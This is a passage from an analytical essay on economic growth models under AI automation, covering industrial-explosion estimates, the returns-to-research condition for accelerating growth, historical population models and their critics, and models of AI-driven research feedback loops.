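These rates are far above the 3.3% in the simple example, partly because firms reinvest everything in all but the last row. Full reinvestment would raise growth to 28% a year even with a capital-output ratio of 3. The rest of the increase comes from a different mix of industries. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, while most consumer services disappear. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries gives similar results, with doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years after excluding two countries with unreliable data. An earlier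 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimated that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, presents the estimates for a wider audience. He writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect growth, but in the series itself, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do today. Growth would still be very fast, but the cost of replacing people affects it noticeably. That cost is also uncertain, because the amount of computation needed to match a human brain has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

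A robot price of $30,000 would easily pass Trammell and Korinek's test for when firms start to build robots. The series puts productive capital in the United States at about $34 trillion, or roughly $200,000 for each of the country's 165 million workers. Under the test, a machine that could do everything a worker does would be worth building at any price below about $400,000, if it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run. On these figures, robots' limited abilities are a much bigger obstacle than their price.

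### The transition from today's economy

An economy cannot adopt the fastest-growing mix of industries immediately, because it starts with few robots and too few factories that make machines. Suppose, for example, that investors put 10% of today's output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it produces and expands by 50% a year. If the sector needs $1.50 of capital per dollar of output, it matches the size of the old economy after 4.3 years. If investors put in only 1%, it takes 8.7 years, which is only about twice as long because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment.

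Binder modelled the transition in more detail, with 71 industries and a planner who divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Electricity output grows more slowly, because power stations need a lot of capital and the economy already produces so much electricity. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. During the build-out, prices of physical goods rise, and factories may even hire more people.

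The planner moves resources as soon as automation is possible, but real investors would first have to believe in it, obtain permits and fix early failures. Binder expects such delays to postpone the boom by a few years. He also expects rivalry between firms and between countries to keep reinvestment high, and calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that anyone would want so much output, except for an arms race or some vast ideological project. Binder's figures suggest that ordinary demand could absorb the extra output for a while, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

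### How far the estimates can be trusted

The calculation assumes full automation, so it provides no evidence that full automation will happen, as the series acknowledges. The series describes the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that AI will not automate everything. The calculation shows that if AI does automate everything, the time needed to reproduce ordinary machinery is unlikely to keep growth in single digits.

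The model covers 398 industries, but figures for capital use exist for only about 70 groups of industries, so each industry takes its group's value. The model treats the United States as a closed economy, although the country imports many of the machines and chips it would need. The model also assumes that industries can multiply in size without changing their methods. Binder considers this conservative, because engineers would redesign factories that no longer needed people. That is plausible, but nobody has run such an economy, and tables from 2017 would not show new bottlenecks.

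Resources would begin to matter after a few doublings. A fourfold increase in the capital stock would use up most of the recoverable oil. Using solar power and batteries at the costs expected for 2030 raises the doubling time, excluding construction delays, from 0.9 to 1.5 years. According to the series, copper costs will probably become hard to predict once the economy is about ten times its present size, as miners exhaust the ores from which they can easily separate the metal, though aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. These limits leave room for several years of very fast growth, but they make extrapolating it over decades unreliable.

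Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change drastically. This makes the estimates hard to compare with forecasts of 30% growth in world output. If machines and steel doubled every year while their prices collapsed, and people spent most of their income on things that remained scarce, measured GDP could grow much more slowly. In Trammell and Korinek's case of automated machine-building, consumption grows at a third of the rate of capital, which gives an idea of how large the gap could be.

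### Signs of substitution

Current data show little sign that capital is replacing labour on the scale these models require. Trammell and Korinek (2025 revision) report that capital and labour are still gross complements and that growth is not accelerating, which agrees with tests by the economist William Nordhaus. One of them also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence that machines are beginning to drive their own production.

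*Explosive growth from substitution* (2026) draws on research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson into the British Industrial Revolution. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. In the earlier economy, this would have made land scarcer and driven up rents, but rents stayed almost flat. The essay concludes that land had become less important, most likely because coal and steam power replaced energy from fields and forests. Growth took off as the economy escaped its dependence on land, and AI might free today's economy from its dependence on labour in the same way.

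The comparison supports the idea that replacing a fixed input can raise growth for a long time. It is weaker evidence about how fast growth would be, since Britain's growth was explosive only by the standards of earlier centuries and never came near 30% a year. Imported food and cotton would also have eased the pressure on British land. According to the essay itself, labour has far more varied uses than farmland, and labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s.

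The essay proposes measuring how much labour the AI industry still needs across its whole supply chain, from chip design and manufacturing to data-centre construction and electricity. If wages make up most of the cost of an additional data centre, the industry cannot expand much without more workers. If the wage share is small and falling, capital is becoming able to produce AI labour largely by itself, and Y = A·K describes that part of the economy increasingly well. The essay found no serious attempt to estimate this share.

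## When every input can accumulate: the condition for accelerating growth

In the economies of the previous section, the pace of technological improvement did not depend on output. But research costs money, and a richer economy can afford more of it. If AI systems do the research, extra output can buy researchers as directly as it buys machines. Growth then reinforces itself through both better technology and more capital, and whether it accelerates depends on the combined strength of the two effects.

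Growth theorists were looking for this kind of feedback long before they thought about AI. Romer (1989), in *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth*, explains why. If production needs some input in fixed supply, such as land, and doubling every input only doubles output, diminishing returns to capital make growth fade even if people invest everything they produce. In 1986 Romer had avoided this by treating K as a mixture of machines and knowledge and giving it an exponent of one or more. He admitted that this hid a good deal, because the model did not represent knowledge separately. The models that economists now apply to AI include knowledge as a separate variable.

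### Deriving the condition

Let output be

Y = A·K^a

where K now stands for everything that an economy can build, including the computers that run AI workers. The exponent a measures the returns to all these accumulable inputs together. If nothing else matters for production, an economy can double its output by building a second copy of everything, and a is one.

Technology follows the idea production function

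dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The growth rate of technology, A, is c·R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, and is lower when more effort is wasted by having more researchers work at once. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort.

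Now suppose that the economy spends a constant share of its output on research. On a steady path, research effort and capital both grow at the same rate as output, g. The growth of output is the growth of technology plus a times the growth of capital:

g = (λ/β)·g + a·g

If a + λ/β is below one, the only solution is zero. Any growth produces too little new technology and capital to keep itself going, and it fades. If the sum is exactly one, the economy can grow steadily at any rate. If

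a + λ/β > 1

growth produces more than enough to sustain itself, and the rate keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition with different letters. In this model the acceleration ends in a finite-time singularity, because each doubling of output makes the next one arrive sooner by a large enough margin.

### The estimate of 0.32

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the usual source for λ/β. It compared research effort with its results in American firms, industries and products, and found that effort was rising steeply while research productivity fell. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep income per head growing at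 a constant rate.

If λ is one, their estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.1, so λ/β is about 0.32. As a check, effort that doubles every 13 years grows by a little over 5% a year, and 0.32 times that is about 1.7%, a plausible rate for American productivity growth.

With λ/β at 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises technology by 25%. The table shows how output changes when an economy doubles its accumulable inputs and technology has had time to respond.

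| Exponent a | Output from doubling the inputs alone | Output with the better technology | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1.26 times | 1.57 times | Fades unless population grows |
| 0.68 | 1.60 times | 2.00 times | Borderline |
| 0.80 | 1.74 times | 2.17 times | Accelerates |
| 1.00 | 2.00 times | 2.50 times | Accelerates |

Erdil and Besiroglu report a threshold of 0.68 for accelerating growth. They think this threshold is much lower than the returns to scale that economists usually measure, which would make acceleration hard to avoid once AI can replace people throughout the economy.

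The row with an exponent of 0.33 describes an economy that can accumulate machines but not workers, so the sum is about 0.65. Such an economy can grow forever only if its population does, and its output grows 1.9 times as fast as its population. Rich countries have grown faster than this because a rising share of their people went into research. Davidson describes their steady growth as a balance between a growing number of researchers and diminishing returns to research.

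In a competitive economy, each input's exponent equals its share of income, so growth starts to accelerate when human workers and fixed resources together receive less than 32% of income. In today's economies they receive about two thirds, and capital receives about a third.

But an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, takes the same figure from Bloom and colleagues as a sign that an explosion is unlikely. In its model, growth explodes only if the share of research jobs that AI takes over reaches β. A share cannot exceed one, so with β at 3.1 this never happens. However, the essay considers AI only as a tool for research and sets aside AI labour in the rest of the economy as science fiction. Erdil and Besiroglu assume such labour from the start. They and the essay largely agree about the returns to research but disagree about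 what AI will be able to do.

The estimate is less certain than its two decimal places imply. The OECD essay reports work by Klüppel and Knott, who measured research productivity differently and found that ideas are not getting harder to find. In their data, β is slightly negative, but so is λ, at −0.10, which means that additional researchers slow progress. The essay attributes this to faults in how companies organise research. If those faults persisted, adding millions of AI researchers would not help and could slow progress, whatever the value of a. But it is hard to see why they would persist in laboratories that no longer depend on human managers.

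Another problem, which Solow raised in 1994, is that many improvements come from production workers, engineers and customers, and never appear in a research budget. If so, a calculation that credits research with all productivity growth overestimates λ/β. That would not necessarily weaken the feedback, since people also learn more from production when they produce more, but 0.32 would then measure something broader than the returns to hiring researchers.

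### How much fixed inputs would have to matter

Land and minerals lower a because an economy cannot make more of them. If doubling every physical input, including land, doubles output, a equals one minus the income share of the fixed inputs. That share would have to exceed 32% to prevent acceleration.

With the 5% share from the previous section, which is higher than today's, a is 0.95 and a + λ/β is 1.27, so growth accelerates. The fixed input kept growth at a constant rate in that section only because technology improved at a constant pace. When technology responds to output, technology's growth rate rises too.

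If resources are gross complements to machines, however, the resource share of income rises as the economy grows, and a falls. An economy could then pass the threshold, accelerate for a while and drop below it again. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some resource must eventually have this effect and ask how soon. Only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. Even if each dollar of output kept needing as much land as it does now, output could grow almost a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 18 years.

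They also tried to estimate the risk from history. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one new bottleneck has appeared in that time, the slowdown in population growth. Treating bottlenecks as random events that occur at this average rate, they get a 40% chance that another one appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They consider the true probability substantially lower, partly because the threshold of 0.68 leaves so much room. A single past bottleneck is weak evidence for any percentage, but it shows that an input can stop accumulating for reasons that the earlier record would not have revealed.

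### When people were the accumulable input

For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more inventors. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model. Output comes from people and a fixed amount of land. When technology improves, the land can feed more people, and the population grows until income per head is back at the level where births match deaths. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. Since population can grow only as technology allows, its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

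dN/dt = b·N²

where N is population and b is a constant. This equation has a finite-time singularity. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population figures and announced, presumably in jest, that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years. Some of them are:

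| Year | Population | Annual growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.005% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1200 | 360 million | 0% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. Disasters temporarily pushed growth below the line. For example, the Mongol invasions explain the zero growth recorded for 1200.

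Kremer also worked out the model with the more general idea production function used above. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

N^(λ − (1−a)·β)

where a is the exponent on labour. The power is positive exactly when a + λ/β exceeds one. It is the condition for AI labour again, with people in place of machines. Kremer's estimates of the power ranged from 0.9 to 1.4.

His most original evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut the world into regions that could no longer exchange ideas. If people are the source of technology, larger regions with more people should have pulled ahead. By 1500 the order was as predicted:

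| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 |

The Americas had cities and calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and the Tasmanians lacked even those. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculated that if population had no influence on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

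That calculation treats the regions as differing only in size, although they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicts the regions' ranking better than their population densities. When calibrated to match the Old World, it predicts 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the actual figure, and the calibration makes the effect of population on growth about six times as large as in Kremer's own regressions. The regions are still a better test than modern countries. Belgium, for example, uses ideas from everywhere, so we can't use its small population to test whether more people produce more ideas.

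### The demographic transition and Davidson's argument

In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback stops because population growth slows, not because ideas run short. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves faster, population can't keep up and income per head rises. At low incomes, people have more surviving children as they get richer, but at high incomes they have fewer. Population growth therefore slows, so the earlier acceleration ends up causing what is known as the demographic transition.

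Davidson bases his main argument on this history. The growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to the data reaches infinity in 2047. He does not trust this extrapolation, because income per head in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% or so for 150 years, and the recent data are more reliable. He argues that one theory explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth. Growth accelerated while more output led to more people, and levelled off after about 1880, when more output no longer had that effect. AI systems that can replace people would let more output create more workers again, so he expects acceleration to resume by default.

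AI labour could also grow much faster than human populations, which grow by a few per cent a year at most. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the highest sustained growth rates of output have been of the same order. Population growth would not limit an economy that could build its workers.

### Criticism of the ancient data

Much of the early population record may be guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little support for a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy in several other data sets, including archaeological ones. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump explains that about as well as a long acceleration does.

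Kremer had anticipated part of this. He argued that random errors would work against his result, because underestimating population in one period makes growth look too fast just when population looks small. He also got similar results from three other series. But agreement among historical series is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share data. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's estimates for the period before 1500 draw heavily on the same source as Kremer's, and Bradford De Long's rely on Kremer's own population figures.

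In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He replied that dropping them leaves the theory with one fewer data point, while the data since 1500 are more reliable and clearly show acceleration. He also objected that a history of separate jumps needs more parameters to fit the same facts. David Roodman, who has fitted his own model to the record, added that a singularity occurs if the growth rate is proportional to any positive power of output, not only to output itself. He estimates that power at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. He conceded that the data are so poor that sophisticated statistics add little.

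Garfinkel's point about the model itself seems more serious. He found that it may no longer predict accelerating growth when one of its parameters comes from recent data, as happens with the estimate from Bloom and colleagues. Kremer put the income share of land in farming societies at a third, which he considered generous. That makes a two thirds, so a + 0.32 falls just short of one and the model predicts no acceleration in the ancient world. With a land share of 10%, which Kremer also tried, the model does predict acceleration.

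Kremer's calibration gives a much higher λ/β of 2, mostly because he counts research effort differently. He compared 2% annual growth in technology with 1% population growth, whereas Bloom and colleagues compared productivity growth with research effort that grew by more than 4%. Their measure is more cautious and closer to what AI researchers would add. But anyone who uses 0.32 for the future and cites Kremer's history as confirmation has to explain why research returns were higher in the past, or why land mattered less than Kremer's upper estimate. The history makes the mechanism plausible but only weakly supports any particular value of λ/β.

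### Solow's objection

Solow thought that growth models with a high exponent on capital failed on theoretical grounds. In 1994 he criticised the models that followed Romer's, in which growth is steady because returns to accumulable inputs are exactly constant. It was well known that growth in these models would die out if returns were slightly diminishing, and Solow pointed out that slightly increasing returns would be just as damaging to the models.

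He took an economy with a constant workforce and output

Y = K^(1+h)

in which people invest a fraction s of output after replacing worn-out machines. With h = 0.05, 20% more capital yields 21% more output, an effect so small that economists might not be able to detect it. Yet if people save 10% and the capital stock equals one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years.

The date follows from a test that works for any production function f(K). The economy adds s·f(K) units of capital a year, so one more unit takes 1/(s·f(K)) years. The time needed to get from today's capital stock K₀ to an infinite one is the sum of all these intervals:

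T = (1/s) · ∫ dK/f(K), from K₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, there is a singularity after T years. If it is infinite, there is none. With constant returns, f(K) = K, every doubling takes equally long and infinitely many doublings take forever. With f(K) = K^(1+h), the doublings get shorter fast enough for the sum to be finite, however small h is, and it comes to

T = (K/Y)/(s·h)

where K/Y is today's capital-output ratio. Solow noted that some functions with increasing returns still fail the test. One example is f(K) = K·ln K, for which the growth rate s·ln K rises without limit but so slowly that output stays finite on every date.

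Solow called his capital-output ratio of 1 conservative, but a higher ratio delays the date at which output becomes infinite. With a ratio of 3, his economy takes 600 years to reach that point. The date also depends heavily on the other assumptions. If h is 0.25, the saving rate is 25% and the ratio is 3, output becomes infinite in 48 years. Growth in that economy starts at 10% a year and passes 30% after 31 years.

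Solow used these dates to rebut the defence that a singularity might be too remote to matter. With his saving rate and a ratio of 1, h would have to be 0.00001 for the singularity to be a million years away. Steady growth in such a model therefore requires returns that are constant to within a margin too small to measure, and he wrote that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

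### What the objection refutes

Solow's calculation is strong evidence about the past. If returns to accumulable inputs had been noticeably increasing in the twentieth century, growth in the leading economies should have sped up, and it did not. Those who expect AI to cause a takeoff can agree, since their own figures put a + λ/β at about 0.65 when labour was human, well below one. They claim that AI would raise a by letting an economy build its own workers, which no economy could do in the past century.

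The forecast that full automation leads to constant growth at some higher rate requires a + λ/β to equal exactly one. Acceleration requires only that a exceed 0.68. Steady growth below that threshold doesn't require an exact value either. At a = 0.6, for example, output growth would settle at five times the growth rate of the human population, although it would stop if the population stopped growing.

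In his Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond calls the explosive growth in Davidson's work and in Erdil and Besiroglu's a trivial consequence of knife-edge assumptions, because diminishing returns set in as soon as the exponent on capital drops a little below one. This is correct if technology does not respond to output. If it does, the exponent can fall to about 0.68 before growth stops accelerating. Hammond acknowledges this figure later in the essay, so his disagreement is with the research estimate behind it.

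Solow also treated infinite output as absurd in itself, but added that such calculations should never be taken literally. The equations don't show whether an economy would leave a path towards infinite output when growth reached 5% or 50%.

### How far growth can accelerate before it meets a limit

Solow's formula also gives dates for the model with research. If λ is one, that economy approaches a path on which output is proportional to K^(a + λ/β), so h is simply the amount by which a + λ/β exceeds one. Suppose again that people save 25% after depreciation and that the capital-output ratio is 3 when AI takes over:

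| Exponent a | h | Growth at the start | Growth passes 30% after | Output infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 11% | 24 years | 38 years |
| 0.93 | 0.25 | 10% | 31 years | 48 years |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 9% | 69 years | 100 years |
| 0.70 | 0.02 | 8.5% | 430 years | 600 years |

An economy just above the threshold therefore accelerates, but too slowly for a takeoff within a lifetime. For that, a has to be well above 0.68, and fixed inputs that receive even a fifth of income would delay 30% growth by several decades.

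Resource limits look tighter when compared with how much output must grow to raise the growth rate. Along the path with a = 1, output has to grow about 13,000-fold for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Based on Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of available land, output could expand only about a hundredfold if it needs land in proportion. Over that expansion, the growth rate could only triple, for example from 3% to 9% or from 10% to 30%.

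Increasing returns alone are therefore unlikely to raise the world economy's growth rate from today's level to 30% a year before land or energy becomes scarce, unless technology greatly reduces the need for both. Most of the increase in growth would have to come at the beginning, when machines replace workers and the economy can suddenly expand as fast as it can build machines.

### Does the whole economy have increasing returns?

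Hammond's main objection to the research estimate is that increasing returns in one place need not add up to increasing returns everywhere. New York becomes more productive when talented people move there, but the towns they leave become less so, and crowding eventually limits the city too. A pizzeria may invest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but the new techniques are no use once its customers tire of pizza and want hamburgers. He quotes the economist Steven Bond-Smith, who says growth theorists widely recognise this "scale effect" as an error in aggregation. In newer models, a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products, so progress on each product does not speed up.

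The New York example does not carry over well to AI. The city gains workers that other places lose, whereas building AI workers adds to the total number. Crowding would still matter, but it is a form of land scarcity, which a lower value of *a* already represents.

The pizzeria argument is the better one. If the number of products grew as fast as research effort, more researchers would never accelerate technology. But the estimate of 0.32 compares research effort with productivity across the entire American economy, over decades in which the number of products grew enormously, so any loss from spreading researchers more thinly has already lowered the estimate. The objection would succeed if the number of products grew faster, relative to research effort, in an AI economy than it has so far, but Hammond gives no reason to expect that.

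Even if technology kept improving at a constant rate however much research the economy did, growth would not return to today's rate. By the results of the previous section, it would accelerate without a singularity, or settle at a much higher constant rate if some input were fixed.

### Will research returns hold up?

Hammond also cites the finding that ideas are getting harder to find as evidence against explosive growth. The threshold already accounts for this finding, because the β of 3.1 measures how quickly research productivity falls. If ideas were not getting harder to find, β would be zero, and technology would accelerate with any growth in research effort.

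His doubt that the estimate will last is more substantial. He expects the returns to research to shrink towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, and he sees no good reason to trust present estimates so far outside the data. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, allowing that current estimates may be too high and that returns may fall as technology advances. If λ/β were half as large, the threshold for a would rise from 0.68 to 0.84. If λ/β were zero, growth would accelerate only if a exceeded one.

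A takeoff would depart further from the historical record in research effort than in technology. On the path with a = 1, technology triples while growth rises from 10% to 30%. At its past rate of about 1.7% a year, technology would triple in about 65 years, so the required inventions need not be more remote than those expected within a long lifetime. Research effort, however, would have to grow about ninetyfold in 27 years, compared with about threefold at its historical pace. The untested assumption is therefore that so many researchers can work at once without duplicating one another's work or waiting for experiments to finish. The model represents this with λ, which the estimate sets to one for convenience. AI research may also have different returns from research in general, which is why some models treat software and hardware separately.

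Hammond illustrates diminishing returns to labour with Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants has made each additional worker worth very little. In that example, the number of workers rises while other inputs stay roughly fixed. In the takeoff models, the economy builds more machines and more workers together, and *a* measures the combined return to both.

Even if research returns vanished, growth could still be fast. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy with no technical progress, in which machines and AI workers together have constant returns, would grow by 30% a year if an AI worker cost $15,000 and people invested a fifth of output. The calculation leaves out most depreciation and the cost of robots. At ten times the price per worker, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hammond's doubts about research therefore matter mainly for whether growth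 keeps accelerating, while the size of the initial jump depends on what it costs to replace a person.

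## AI that improves AI: models of the research feedback loop

The figure of 0.32 for the returns to research is an average over the whole American economy. AI companies do a narrower kind of research, and its results feed directly back into the research. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which can then improve the software again. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could run much faster than the loops in the previous sections, because a company can copy an improved program in minutes but needs years to build factories.

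### Better software on the same hardware

Let C be the hardware available for running AI researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that one unit of hardware can do. The quantity of AI labour is then

L = C·A

If AI systems do all the research, L takes the place of research effort in the idea production function:

dA/dt = c·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = c·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

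Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago. With fixed hardware, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it keeps rising if λ exceeds β. This is the earlier condition a + λ/β > 1 with a set to zero, because only software accumulates. The economy-wide λ/β of 0.32 is well below 1, so a software explosion requires returns about three times those of ordinary research.

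Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an intuitive version of this test in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* The measure is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is one, this number is 1/β. If software efficiency doubles once, the next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes the same time as the last. If it doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

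The table assumes that software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report roughly that pace since 2012 in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their 2026 paper for a wider audience.

| β, with λ = 1 | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Growth rate after a tenfold improvement | Efficiency infinite after |
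|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.2 times the initial rate | 1.8 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 times | 4.6 years |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.1 times | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | Unchanged | Never |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 times | Never |

A small difference in β separates a singularity within five years from a gradual slowdown. In the last row, AI does all the research and the feedback loop still operates, but growth slows because each improvement increases the difficulty of the next one by more than it increases the research workforce.

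### Loops through hardware and output

In reality, hardware is not fixed. AI companies have doubled the world's AI computing power about every seven months since 2022. AI could also help design better chips, and a richer economy could buy more of them. Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in one condition. A simplified version of their model shows where the condition comes from.

AI labour is the product of software efficiency, the computing power that a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent on computers. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%, and AI does a fraction f of the tasks in each part of the economy. This has four effects:

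- Software research effort rises by f%, which eventually raises software efficiency by f/β%. The authors' β for software is 1.
- Hardware research effort rises by f% too. With a β of only 0.2, computing power per dollar rises by 5f%.
- AI labour produces more goods and services. If labour receives two thirds of income, output rises by two thirds of f%, and reinvestment in ordinary capital increases this to f%. Spending on computers rises with output.
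- General research improves technology in the rest of the economy. Its β of 3.1, together with the same reinvestment, raises output by f/(3.1 × 2/3)%, or about 0.48f%.

If these effects together add more than another 1% to AI labour, the loop sustains itself and growth accelerates. With a separate f for each part of the economy, the condition is

f(software)/1 + f(hardware)/0.2 + f(goods) + f(general)/(3.1 × 2/3) > 1

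The thresholds follow directly:

| Where AI automates tasks | Sum with full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100%, and then only borderline |
| Goods and services only | 1 | 100%, and then only borderline |

The last row is the economy from the section on capital, in which machines do all the work and Y = A·K. Its sum is exactly one, so with constant technology it grows at a constant rate.

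Hardware research accounts for most of the total because each doubling of research effort has historically made chips about 32 times better. In their summary, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the impact of automating one in final production, but these values give five times the impact. The 13% threshold therefore depends heavily on whether chips keep improving as they have. If β for hardware rose to 1, the value for software, the threshold would be 29%. If chips stopped improving, it would be 40%.

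Growth rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. In the simplified model, automating 7% of tasks everywhere doubles the long-run growth rate, 10% raises it 3.6-fold and 12% almost ninefold. The paper puts the share needed for a doubling at 8%.

The 13% threshold is somewhat suspect. Computers took over calculations that engineers once did by hand, and both hardware and software improved enormously, yet growth did not explode. The remaining human tasks probably held research back. The authors acknowledge that their model rules out such bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly one. They also study an economy with bottlenecks, in which growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

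### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, a singularity occurs within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. The terms of their condition then add up to 1.32, with 1 from full automation of software research, 0.25 from hardware research, and about 0.07 from the other two sectors together.

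Software research alone is only borderline, but it responds strongly to any growth in hardware. With λ and β both equal to one, the equation for software becomes dA/dt = c·C·A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to the amount of hardware. If software efficiency starts by tripling every year and hardware doubles every seven months, then after seven months software is improving ninefold a year, and after fourteen months 81-fold a year. A singularity occurs because better software also speeds up the growth of hardware. If hardware grew at a steady rate, software would accelerate without reaching a singularity.

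The simulation leaves out tasks that hold back the rest, and the authors describe it in their summary as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. They also list physical constraints on building computers among the factors that would determine the speed of the process. The six-year figure therefore depends on one set of assumptions about speed, because the condition itself does not determine how fast the process runs.

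*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the same mathematics as Solow's calculation for capital to AI capability that improves in proportion to a power of its current level. An exponent above one is enough for a singularity, but the date also depends on where the process starts and how fast it runs. If automation made software research ten times faster from the start, every date in the first table would arrive in a tenth of the time, but each β would stay on the same side of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues accept that an economy just above their threshold may need many decades to reach infinite output.

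A software explosion would also not necessarily cause an equally large rise in output. Suppose AI does 5% of the work of producing goods and services, and better software raises the quantity of AI labour a millionfold. In the simplified model, output only doubles, apart from any gains in general technology. Software progress can cause an economic takeoff only if AI does much more of the economy's work or greatly speeds up research in other fields.

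### More researchers or better ones

The equation L = C·A treats a twofold gain in efficiency as a doubling of the number of researchers. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and says that it does not model an actual explosion of intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that only the total quantity of research labour matters, because a large enough group of first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

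His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of hardware. Research requires every task, and the tasks are gross complements. The table shows how much research an organisation could do with AI compared with what its human researchers could do alone, using his formula and his central elasticity of 0.61.

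| AI labour relative to human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

An organisation whose AI can do half the tasks gains little from more AI labour, because people still have to do the other half. Greater capability doesn't help much either if AI labour is scarce. In the first row, AI that can do 99% of the tasks adds no more than AI that can do half of them, because the same computers have to cover more work.

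A software explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Suppose that whenever technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. With an elasticity σ between tasks, Tadepalli's two conditions are

λ·η > β and λ·μ > (1 − σ)·β

The first condition is the earlier one, λ > β, when A measures efficiency directly (η = 1). The second ensures that human tasks disappear fast enough to keep up. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other, because the slower process eventually determines the pace.

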